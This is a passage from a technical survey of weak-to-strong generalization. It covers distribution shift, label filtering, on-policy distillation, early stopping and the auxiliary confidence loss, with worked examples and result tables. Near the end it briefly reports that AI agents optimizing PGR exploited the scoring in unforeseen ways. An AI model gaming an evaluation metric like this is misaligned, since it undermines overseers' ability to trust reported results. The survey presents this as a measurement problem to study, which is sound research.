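The theory can accommodate this if we treat each question and all its items as a single example. The proof then works as before, with *n* now the number of questions. With ten items per question, the first error term grows by a factor of about 1.8.

Putting items from the same question in both the teacher's and the student's data would be a more serious problem. If a question has one correct and one incorrect item, a teacher that has learned one item's label can infer the other's. Its weak labels for such items would then be more accurate than its labels on new questions. Splitting the data by question, as Burns and colleagues did, avoids this but leaves the items within each half dependent.

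### Testing on different inputs

The misfit theorem can fail when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, even with unlimited data. Suppose inputs come in two kinds, A and B, and the correct output is always 0. The teacher outputs 1 on A and 0 on B. The student can output any number but must give the same one for both kinds. The student's function class is convex and contains the target, so the theorem applies to the training distribution.

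| Share of A in training | Share of A in testing | Student's output | Gain in training distribution | Gain in test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.71 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the student extends the teacher's mistake to inputs that the teacher gets right. In the second, the student learns mostly from correct labels and applies what it learned where the teacher is wrong. The misfit is the same in both rows, 0.09 on the training distribution and 0.73 on the test distribution, so we can't use it to distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues' results on spurious correlations also depend on how the mix of groups changes.

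The second row is the hopeful case for supervising difficult tasks. People can often label easy examples reliably but want a model's help with hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization and describe a version with reliable labels on the easy examples and none on the hard ones.

They tested the idea on chess puzzles, which have Elo difficulty ratings based on how human players do against them. Training only on puzzles below a rating cutoff improved the student's average result but did not help on puzzles rated above 2000. This is weak support for the hopeful case, because an average that includes many easier puzzles can rise without any transfer to the hardest ones.

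Among the main theorems, only Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's expansion result for unlabeled inputs addresses this situation. It would apply only if enough hard puzzles had easy neighbors and the student treated neighbors alike. Puzzles that use a tactic found only in hard puzzles would have no easy neighbors.

### Teachers on unfamiliar data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies teachers that label data unlike their own training data, but the students' training and test data come from the same distribution. The misfit theorem allows the teacher's mismatch because it makes no assumption about how the teacher learned.

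In the first experiment by Jeon and colleagues, AlexNet learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures and then labeled corrupted pictures to train a DINO vision model. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. The table shows four further experiments with the same teacher and student, averaged over ten runs. RAVEN is a method that Jeon and colleagues propose for combining several teachers.

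| Dataset | What differs from the teacher's training data | Teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, RAVEN with three teachers | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| iWildCam, animal photos | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW, satellite images | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

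The plain student gained 12 points without a shift and an average of about 1 point with a shift, although the ceilings left far more room to improve on the shifted data. These students were linear classifiers on frozen features, the kind the theory describes best. The misfit theorem bounds the loss, so the drops in accuracy don't refute it, but they show that it may imply little about accuracy, even with frozen features and matching training and test data. Unfamiliar inputs may also make a teacher's mistakes more systematic, for instance if the teacher confuses a new background with a particular animal.

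RAVEN gives each teacher a weight and learns the weights along with the student:

1. Find the examples on which all the teachers agree, and train the student on them with equal weights.
2. On all the examples, alternate between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights. Both updates reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the weighted average of the teachers' predictions.

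The most accurate teacher usually ended up with the largest weight, even though the procedure used no correct labels. A student that starts out fairly accurate will agree most with accurate teachers. But a teacher whose mistakes the student shares or can easily copy would also get a large weight. Simply averaging three teachers accounts for about 3 of the 5 points that RAVEN added on the shifted image datasets.

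Shift did less harm in language tasks. Plain students outperformed their teachers in all five text-classification settings with shifted data and in both preference-learning settings. For Qwen2.5-7B on product reviews, PGR was 0.30 when the reviewers were absent from the teacher's training data and 0.53 when they were present. When the teacher was trained to judge helpfulness and the student to judge harmlessness, PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 when both were trained on harmlessness. The student had more training examples in the shifted settings, so these comparisons may understate the harm.

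### Choosing which labels to trust

If a teacher is reliable on only some inputs, the student could use the teacher's labels only on those inputs. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) replace weak labels with the student's own answers on questions it can probably answer correctly. They had Qwen-14B answer questions from ARC, a set of school science exams, and trained it to predict which of its answers were correct. On the target task, they used the model's answer as the label if its predicted probability of being correct was above 0.8. Otherwise they used the teacher's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

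The table shows PGR with Qwen-1.8B as the teacher. The middle row is a control in which the student also learned to predict its own correctness on ARC, but trained only on weak labels for the target task.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Same, plus the prediction task on ARC | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Selective labels | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

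On SciQ and BoolQ, most of the improvement came from the extra task, which uses correct labels from ARC. Selection added 7 to 15 points of PGR.

The method also depends on the classifier working outside ARC. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often it gives a higher score to a question the model can answer than to one it can't, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on ARC reached 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ. On the math problems of GSM8K, which differed most from its training data, it did no better than chance, at 48%, although a classifier trained on GSM8K reached 69%.

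The filter in *Trust Functions*, which judges labels by the teacher's internal activations, also has to work on new datasets. For general knowledge, *Trust Functions* trained the filter on labeled questions from the MMLU benchmark, then used it to select weak labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. Each method trained its students with LoRA on the same number of examples.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
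|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels were about as good as correct ones in both cases, but both students were already much more accurate than their teachers before training. The filter worked across datasets with the same answer format but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

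Filtering improves the labels but shifts the inputs. With the Qwen teacher, about 98% of the selected general-knowledge labels were correct. Because the teacher's error on that selected distribution is only about 2%, the misfit theorem could guarantee a gain of at most about 2 points there. The theorem doesn't cover the student's advantage on the remaining questions. In chess, the filter also favored easier puzzles. Qwen3-14B reached 44.1% with the filtered puzzles and 35.9% with a control set of randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty, so easier inputs alone don't explain the filter's success.

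The i.i.d. assumption is more useful for calibrating such a filter than for bounding the student's error. Given *n* independent, correctly labeled examples that score above a fixed trust threshold, the true share of wrong labels above it is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

observed share + √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*))

With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.05. It is small because it concerns a single proportion rather than every function a network could learn. In one test of this rule, where the target was at most 10% wrong labels, the chosen threshold met the target and kept 16% of the examples. Trying many thresholds on the same examples weakens the guarantee unless the calculation accounts for this.

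### Training on the student's own text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a whole response, and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities after every prefix, meaning the text up to that point. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the student then writes new responses. This trains the student on the prefixes that its own mistakes lead to, which teacher-written text would not include. However, the teacher has to predict tokens that follow text unlike its own, and the distribution of prefixes changes with every update.

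The usual loss is KL(student ‖ teacher) at each prefix. A student that can represent the teacher's distribution minimizes this loss by copying the teacher, as Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) note in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. Whether copying helps depends on the student's initial performance. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 math competition, above its teacher's 51.3%. Plain on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

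They propose to transfer only what the teacher learned in reinforcement learning (RL), which had rewarded it for answers that a program could verify. If *T* is the teacher after RL and *R* is the same model before it, each possible next token gets the reward

log *T*(token) − log *R*(token)

The reward is positive for tokens that RL made more likely. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point, *S*<sub>0</sub>. For a penalty of strength α, the ideal student gives each response a probability proportional to

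*S*<sub>0</sub> × (*T*/*R*)<sup>1/α</sup>

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and α is 1. RL raised the teacher's probability for the first token from 0.2 to 0.4, and the student's starts at 0.6. Copying the teacher would lower the student's probability to 0.4. The new rule multiplies the student's two probabilities by 2 and 0.75, which gives 1.2 and 0.3. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the first token a probability of 0.8.

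*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar target by adding the difference between two weak models' token scores to the original student's scores. The two weak models don't have to come from before and after RL. Using ordinary models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights, both weaker than the student, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 17.0% to 23.0% on four sets of competition problems.

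Park and colleagues keep a program that checks the student's answers. They compute the update *g* that would raise the student's reward and the direction *d* of the teacher's change under RL, then strengthen the part of *g* that lies along *d*:

new update = *g* + λ(*d*·*g*)*d*

If *g* is (3, 4), *d* is (1, 0) and λ is 0.5, the new update is (4.5, 4). If the first number of *g* were −3, it would become −4.5, so the method also enlarges steps away from the teacher when the checker supports them. For a fixed response, the new update is zero only when the original update is zero, so the teacher does not add a separate target.

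| Method | Student and test | Teacher | Student before | Plain on-policy distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 56.7% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, teacher before and after RL | Qwen3-8B, four competition sets | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, four math benchmarks | 38.7% | 26.0% | 39.4% | 51.9% |

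The rows use different tests. The trained students' scores in the last row are averaged over five points in training, which favors fast learners. Park and colleagues also use correct answers throughout training, so their result does not come from weak supervision alone. Training with the checker and no teacher gave 39.4% on the same benchmarks, so the teacher's direction still helped considerably.

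The changing inputs caused problems in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Training Qwen3-1.7B on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved it further in the teacher's direction than training on 2,000, but its average score on two AIME competitions was lower, 45.6% against 48.8%. They suggest that late in a long response, the text is so unlike what the small models would write that the ratio *T*/*R* becomes large but unreliable. A weak KL penalty can cause the same problem by letting the student drift from text that the teacher can evaluate. The best penalty differed between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not reliably mean better answers.

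Self-generated data does not by itself rule out the misfit theory. If we treat the prompt as the input and the whole response as the output, the prompts can still be i.i.d. Averaged over the student's responses, the per-token KL terms add up to KL(student ‖ teacher) for whole responses, with the arguments in the order that Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem requires. Their projection argument would apply if the student's possible response distributions formed a convex class that contained the target.

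Convexity and copying are again the obstacles for full fine-tuning. Averaging two models' response distributions means picking one model at random and letting it write the entire response, and a single network of the same size generally can't imitate that mixture. For the methods of Feng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, the theorem would compare the student with the constructed target instead of the weak teacher, and it wouldn't show that this target is better than the original student.

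Charikar and colleagues' finite-sample theorem doesn't cover the token-level training data, because each new response depends on earlier updates. Awano and Suzuki's theorem allows the student to generate its own inputs, but only in their two-layer model.

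## How long the student trains, and gains that disappear

In some of their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students lost part of their gain in accuracy on the true labels as training went on. In reward modeling, students close to their teacher in size typically improved until the end, but much larger students often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing one pass through the data. Language tasks showed the same pattern.

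### The cost of training too long

To measure how much of the gain disappeared, Burns and colleagues compared each student at the end of training with the same student at its best point, judged by the true test labels. PGR was about 5 percentage points higher at the best point in reward modeling and 15 points higher on the language tasks.

No one could use this stopping rule in practice, because weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks without reliable labels. Anyone who had such labels could train on them instead. In their main language experiments, Burns and colleagues used a weak-label rule, which keeps the checkpoint that best matches held-out teacher labels. That rule was still 10 points worse than stopping by the true labels, and recovered only about a third of the loss.

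Reward-modeling students trained for one pass over the data and chess students for five, both without early stopping, so the main results on those two tasks reflect any performance the students lost late in training.

Picking the best of many checkpoints also exaggerates the loss, because some score well by luck. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effect in 75 ordinary fine-tuning runs. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on half the test items beat the final one by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

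If the ceiling is 10 points more accurate than the teacher, 5 points of PGR equal only half a point of accuracy, which luck could produce, so the reward-modeling figure is weak evidence by itself. The accuracy curves are better evidence, because the decline appears mainly where the gap between the models is large. The 15 points on language tasks are also harder to attribute to luck.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

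A model overfits in the ordinary sense when it memorizes individual training examples. This requires seeing them repeatedly, lowers accuracy on new examples with the same kind of labels, and lessens with more data. Every example is new during the first pass over a dataset, so repeated exposure can't explain why a student gets worse in that period. The student is learning to predict the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes on questions the student hasn't seen, and more weak labels make this easier.

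This also explains why held-out weak labels are a poor guide to the student's accuracy. Suppose a teacher gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. Midway through training, its student copies 150 of the teacher's 300 mistakes and makes 40 new ones. By the end, it copies 220 and makes 20 new ones. Its agreement with the teacher's labels has risen from 81% to 90%, while its accuracy has fallen from 81% to 76%.

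| | Student's accuracy | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Midway | 81% | 81% |
| End of training | 76% | 90% |

The weak-label rule would select the end of training. It can detect when the student begins to memorize examples, because agreement with the weak labels on held-out questions then falls. But agreement rises when the student copies more of the weak model's mistakes, so the rule treats that as improvement.

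### Two directions learned at different speeds

A model with two numbers is enough to produce the rise and fall. Let the target be (1, 0) and the teacher (1, 0.5), so the teacher is right in the first direction and wrong in the second. Its squared error is 0.25. The student starts at (0, 0) and moves toward the teacher by gradient descent in very small steps, with a learning rate of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Each coordinate closes its distance to the teacher exponentially, so at time *t* the student is at

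(1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, 0.5(1 − e<sup>−0.01*t*</sup>))

and its error on the true task is

e<sup>−2*t*</sup> + 0.25(1 − e<sup>−0.01*t*</sup>)²

The first term is the part of the truth the student hasn't learned yet, and the second is the part of the teacher's mistake the student has already copied. The last column of the table swaps the two learning rates.

| Time | Student's error | Squared distance from teacher | Student's error, rates swapped |
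|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

At *t* = 5 the student has learned almost all of the truth and hardly any of the teacher's mistake, and its error is about 400 times smaller than the teacher's. By *t* = 100 it has copied much of the mistake, and in the limit it matches the teacher exactly. Its distance from the teacher shrinks throughout, so someone monitoring its error on held-out weak labels would never see a reason to stop training.

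With the rates swapped, the student learns the mistake first. Its error rises above its starting value and then falls toward 0.25 from above, so it never beats its teacher. With equal rates, the student's lowest error is 0.20, and that small gain comes from shrinking the teacher's whole answer toward zero, which wouldn't change any yes-or-no decision.

Stopping early therefore helps only if the student learns the truth faster than it learns the teacher's mistakes. In a linear model, how fast the student learns in each direction depends on how much its features vary in that direction. In a pretrained language model, the speed presumably depends on what pretraining has already made prominent.

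### Random-feature models

Medvedev and colleagues study the same mechanism with many directions. Their student trains on the population loss, the average loss over the whole data distribution, which is equivalent to having unlimited weak labels. The student therefore has no individual examples to memorize, but the gain still disappears unless training stops early.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate what happens at each stopping time. They break functions on a *d*-dimensional sphere into components numbered by degree, in order of increasing complexity. The student learns the components of degree *k* after a time of order *d*<sup>*k*+1</sup>, up to a logarithmic factor. The teacher's mistakes are mostly at the degrees where its capacity runs out, so there is a period after the student has learned the target and before it learns those mistakes.

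For example, take a target of degree 2 and a teacher with *d*<sup>7</sup> units, whose error is of order 1/*d*<sup>5</sup>. Their formulas then give these errors:

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*² | Order 1, target not yet learned |
| 2 | *d*³ | 1/*d*<sup>10</sup> |
| 4 | *d*⁵ | 1/*d*<sup>10</sup> |
| 6 | *d*⁷ | 1/*d*⁷ |
| 8 | *d*⁹ | 1/*d*⁵, same as the teacher |

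The student can train *d*² times longer than necessary without reducing the gain at this level of precision. After that, the gain fades in stages. Oliveira and Paquette prove that some improvement of this kind is possible for every target whose components the teacher has the capacity to learn. If the teacher can't learn part of the target, training the student longer doesn't help, because the student can remove the teacher's random variation but can't learn what the labels leave out.

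This model fits the language results in one respect, which is that it shows a decline without memorization, as Burns and colleagues saw within a single epoch. But its student starts from zero, while a language model starts with features that already favor some answers. Also, no one has measured whether small language models' errors lie in directions that larger ones learn slowly.

### Scarce and abundant data

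In Oh and colleagues' model of a linear teacher and a ReLU student, how much it matters when training stops depends on the number of weak labels. A student with enough labels stays accurate however long it trains. When labels are scarce, their Theorem 3.4 covers the whole period from when the student fits the training labels until a very late cutoff, but it doesn't identify an earlier point at which to stop.

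When data are abundant, Theorem 3.6 guarantees a good student only at one early point in training, when the student gives the true answer on every training example, including those the teacher mislabeled. Oh and colleagues don't prove the later decline seen in their simulations, but they attribute it to how the training loss weights examples.

With logistic loss, each example's gradient is weighted by 1/(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>), where *z* is the student's score in favor of the given label. Of every 100 examples in the simulated data, about 30 have both an easy and a hard signal, and the teacher labels these correctly. Another 30 have only hard signals, and the teacher gets about 15 of those wrong. At the start of training, every score is near zero, so every example has a weight of about 0.5. Among examples with hard signals, the roughly 45 correct labels therefore have a total weight of 22.5,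 compared with 7.5 for the 15 or so wrong ones.

Suppose the student later reaches a score of 4 on the examples with both signals, and a score of 2 for the true answer on those with only hard signals. The correctly labeled examples now pull with a total strength of about 2.3, and the 15 mislabeled ones with about 13.2. Because the student already fits the correct labels that taught it the hard signals, those labels now have little effect on training, and the wrong labels can make it forget the hard signals.

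This decline is harder to classify than the one in random-feature models. The simulation with 20,000 labels ran for up to 10,000 passes over the same data, so the student had ample opportunity to memorize the labels. But the teacher's guesses on many of the hard examples follow a fixed linear rule applied to the noise, and the student could have learned that rule too. Measuring how often the student agrees with its teacher on new hard examples would distinguish memorization from learning the rule. If the student agreed with well over half of the teacher's mistakes, that would mean it had learned the rule.

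Awano and Suzuki present their Proposition 2, which bounds how much the student forgets about other tasks by the end of training, as a theoretical justification for early stopping. But Burns and colleagues observed that accuracy on the taught task itself falls later in training, which the proposition doesn't show.

### Theorems without a clock

The misfit theorem describes the student that fits the teacher's labels best, so it doesn't include training time. The student in the two-direction model can represent its teacher, so the theorem predicts no gain for it. The theorem's bound also fails when applied to a partly trained student. At *t* = 1, the teacher's error minus the squared distance between student and teacher is 0.25 − 0.38, which is negative, but the student's error is 0.135.

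Penalizing large weights can substitute for stopping training early. With a penalty of strength λ, the exact solution of ridge regression keeps the fraction *r*/(*r* + λ) of the teacher's answer in a direction with learning rate *r*. With λ = 0.067, the student in the two-direction example keeps 94% of the truth and 13% of the mistake. Its error is about 0.008, well below the teacher's 0.25 but above the 0.0006 from stopping at the right moment.

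The misfit theorem does cover this student. Ridge regression finds the best fit among all functions whose weights stay below a certain size. In a linear model that set is convex, and here it contains the target but not the teacher. The misfit is about 0.19, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.06. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that students of this kind can improve the rate at which test error falls, again without a stopping time.

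Whether limiting the weights helps with full fine-tuning depends on how close the network stays to linear, since a limit on the weights of a strongly nonlinear network doesn't give a convex class. The limit would also have to be on the distance from the pretrained weights. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay without success, but weight decay usually pulls weights toward zero instead of toward their pretrained values, so this was not a direct test.

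Lang and colleagues' expansion theory doesn't model training time either, but it implies that a student whose gains disappear because it ends up copying its teacher must at some point have stopped treating similar inputs alike. As long as the student treats similar inputs alike, the theory's bound on its error falls as it agrees more with the teacher. At complete agreement, the student would have to be more accurate than the teacher it copies, which is impossible. Researchers could test this implication by checking throughout training whether the student gives the same answer to a question and its paraphrase.

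In theories where the student fits every label, such as Wu and Sahai's, the number of labels plays a role similar to training time. The student needs enough labels, but not too many. During a single pass over the data, the number of labels grows with training time because each step uses new examples. The match is only loose, since the theory lets the student fit all its labels perfectly at each dataset size, while a language model takes only one step on each batch.

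### Training curves for different kinds of error

Burns and colleagues used artificial label sets that were equally accurate but had different errors, and on three datasets they tracked the student's agreement with its supervisor during training. The results give some evidence about learning speed.

| Source of the errors | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| A weak model | Often an early period of generalization, then the student learned the errors |
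| Wrong labels on the longest prompts | The student learned the errors much faster |
| Random flips | Generalization often improved throughout |

The two-direction model would produce this order if the student learns the prompt-length direction quickly, learns the directions that contain a weak model's mistakes more slowly, and random flips lie in no direction that carries over to new questions. Label accuracy was the same in every row, so it can't be the cause of the decline.

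However, this explanation was made after the fact, since nobody measured the speeds separately. A stronger test would train one copy of the student to do the task and another to predict where the teacher is wrong, both from correct labels. The theory predicts a long useful window when the first copy learns much faster than the second, and little or no window otherwise. Researchers could therefore predict the window's length before any weak-to-strong training.

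### Methods against overfitting to weak labels

Since the decline comes from learning the teacher's mistakes, a method can either make them harder to learn or remove them from the data. Burns and colleagues tried several ways to make them harder to learn, but only the auxiliary confidence loss worked. Besides the regularizers already described, they had the student rephrase its inputs and penalized it for answering the two versions differently, which brought no improvement on the datasets they tried.

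Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, take the second approach, on math problems. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The teacher answers each question ten times. If one answer appears often enough, the question and that answer go into the training set. A first student trains on this set.
2. The first student answers the questions that the teacher's filter rejected, again several times each. Its consistent answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on everything.

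The teachers were small chat models and the students were large base models from the same families. The table shows PGR.

| Teacher and student | Benchmark | Plain training | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Deepseek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Deepseek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

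These improvements look larger than they are because PGR divides by the gap between teacher and ceiling. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, and the published figures imply that the gap was only about 5.6 points. The results for both stages are also the best among several filter thresholds, and choosing the best threshold requires true labels, just as choosing the best stopping time does. A PGR above 1 means the students beat models trained on the reference solutions, perhaps because solutions written by a model are easier for another model to learn from.

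As Shi and colleagues tightened the first-stage filter, the labels became more accurate, but the student's performance rose only up to a point and then fell. Label accuracy doesn't reflect the filter's effect on the mix of questions. The average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share about counting and probability dropped from 10.8% to 4.3%. The second stage restores much of the original mix.

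Shi and colleagues use "overfitting" for the harm that wrong labels do to the student by the end of training. Their comparison shows that better labels produce better students, but it doesn't show whether a student trained on filtered labels still performs best before training ends. Like a confidence filter, a consistency filter leaves in the mistakes that the teacher makes every time, which are probably the easiest for the student to learn. The learned filter in *Trust Functions* can also work in a chain where each student teaches a larger one. The chain outperformed direct training by the original teacher as the students got larger.

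Newer results on open models show how much the choice of method matters. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude then searched for better methods for five more days and reached 0.97.

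The agents were trying to raise PGR, a score that requires true labels. Their search therefore resembles using true labels to decide when to stop training, but on a larger scale and with a choice among methods instead of checkpoints. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited the scoring in unforeseen ways, and says the main bottleneck is designing measures that agents can optimize without overfitting. The result shows that weak labels can be enough to nearly reach the ceiling on this dataset, but not how to find the right method without true labels.

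### Stopping without true labels

No rule can find the best stopping time from the weak labels and the student's behavior alone. In the two-direction model, changing only the target from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) makes the teacher perfect, so the student should train for as long as possible. With the original target, it should stop at about *t* = 4.6. The inputs, the teacher's labels and the student's predictions throughout training are the same for both targets, so any rule based on them must stop at the same time. Li and Cai's proof about choosing between teachers has the same structure.

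A stopping rule therefore has to assume something about the teacher's mistakes. One option is to assume the student learns them slowly, and stop training when its agreement with the teacher first levels off. This works well in the two-direction model with the original rates. If the rates are swapped, agreement also levels off early, but by then the student has learned only the mistake.

Checkpoints could also be chosen by how much they agree with one another. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes a rule of this kind that uses only the prompts. The rule's apparent advantage differed by just 0.31 points between the items used for selection and the rest, so it was less prone than choosing by accuracy to pick a checkpoint that scored well by luck. But the study could not establish that either rule improved on the final checkpoint. The agreement rule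 has a further weakness in weak-to-strong training, where late checkpoints may agree because they all copy the teacher.

Choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss can also end training too early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned language-model agents on a teacher's actions. Held-out loss was lowest after about one epoch, but the agents' task success kept rising for several more. Stopping at the lowest loss would have lowered task success by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The paper instead chose checkpoints by task success, which is possible only when someone can check the result.

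True labels would remove the ambiguity, but a small set may not be enough. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is about √(0.1/*n*) with *n* labeled questions. Detecting a difference of one percentage point at two standard errors then takes about 4,000 labels. A few hundred could detect a five-point drop, which would at least show whether a student has trained far too long.

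## The auxiliary confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on its own current answers, rounded to yes or no, as well as on the teacher's labels. The weight on the student's answers grows early in training until it at least equals the weight on the teacher's labels. In the 2023 experiments, the loss roughly tripled the typical PGR on language tasks for the largest student with the smallest teacher. None of the theorems described so far models this loss, so each explanation below extends a theory beyond what its proofs cover.

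### The loss and its schedule

Let *w* be the weak label for a yes-or-no question, *s* the student's probability of "yes", and *h* the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if *s* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Write CE(*q*) = −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*) for the cross-entropy against a target *q*. Burns and colleagues train the student on

loss = (1 − α) CE(*w*) + α CE(*h*)

Since CE(*q*) is linear in *q*, the two terms combine into ordinary cross-entropy against a single mixed target:

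loss = CE((1 − α)*w* + α*h*)

The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student leans toward "yes", so *h* is 1. The target is 0.3 at the start, 0.475 when α reaches 0.25, and 0.825 when α reaches 0.75. It passes one half when α = (0.5 − *w*)/(1 − *w*), which is about 0.29, and from then on it favors the student's answer over the teacher's. The table shows the α at which this happens for other weak labels.

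| Weak label | α at which the student's "yes" wins | Share of training completed, if α rises to 0.5 | Share of training completed, if α rises to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 11% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 18% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 20% | 13% |

Once α reaches 0.5, the student's own answer determines whether the target is above or below one half, regardless of the teacher's probability. The language students made up to two passes over the data, so α stops rising 40% of the way through the first pass. The student sees most of its examples for the first time after that point, when a weak label can no longer override its answer, so the weak labels influence it mostly early in training.

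The weak labels still have some influence later. The push on the student's score for an example equals the target minus *s*. When *s* is just above 0.5 and α is 0.5, a weak label of 0.3 gives an upward push of 0.15, and a weak label of 0.9 gives one of 0.45. Examples where the teacher agrees with the student therefore change the weights more, and because all examples share the same weights, this can change the student's answers to other questions.

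### Why the rounding matters

Rounding lets the student's prediction diverge from the weak label. The table compares several losses for a weak label of 0.3, a student prediction of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Loss | Target | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Half weak label, half the student's unrounded prediction | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled | 0.39 | −0.21 |
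| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.225 |

If the target includes the student's unrounded prediction as a fixed number, the gradient is always (1 − α) times that of the plain loss, which only lowers the effective learning rate. Letting gradients flow through the prediction has more effect, because the extra term then penalizes uncertain predictions.

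Burns and colleagues also tried the product loss in the third row. It adds the two models' log-odds, so it always pushes toward the teacher's side, but only weakly where the student is confident. At a student probability of 0.95, the push is −0.06 instead of −0.65. In preliminary experiments, the product loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. Penalties that only move predictions away from one half helped linear probes, but under full fine-tuning they also generally did worse than the main loss.

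### Results in the 2023 experiments

For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR over the 22 language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. On many datasets, the students recovered almost the whole gap, even with the smallest teachers. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against true labels during development, but they held out the largest model and about half of the datasets. The largest student's result is therefore unlikely to come from tuning on the test data.

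Small students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also didn't help, or made results worse, on some datasets where teacher and student were close in size, and on some where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

With the confidence loss, students agreed less with their teachers, mainly because they copied fewer of the teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

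### Replications on open models

Results on open models are much more modest. Lang, Huang and Li used the loss as a baseline for their selective method, with Qwen-14B as the student.

| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher's accuracy | Plain student | Student with the loss | Change in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | +0.15 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | −0.15 |
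| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | +0.06 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | +0.15 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | +0.15 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 0.00 |

The auxiliary confidence loss helped in four of the six cases. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, the student ended up less accurate than its teacher, even though a large gap between the models should have favored the loss. The product loss, which also feeds the student's own predictions back into its targets, failed on the same combination, at 61.0%, while training on reversed KL divergence reached 66.3%.

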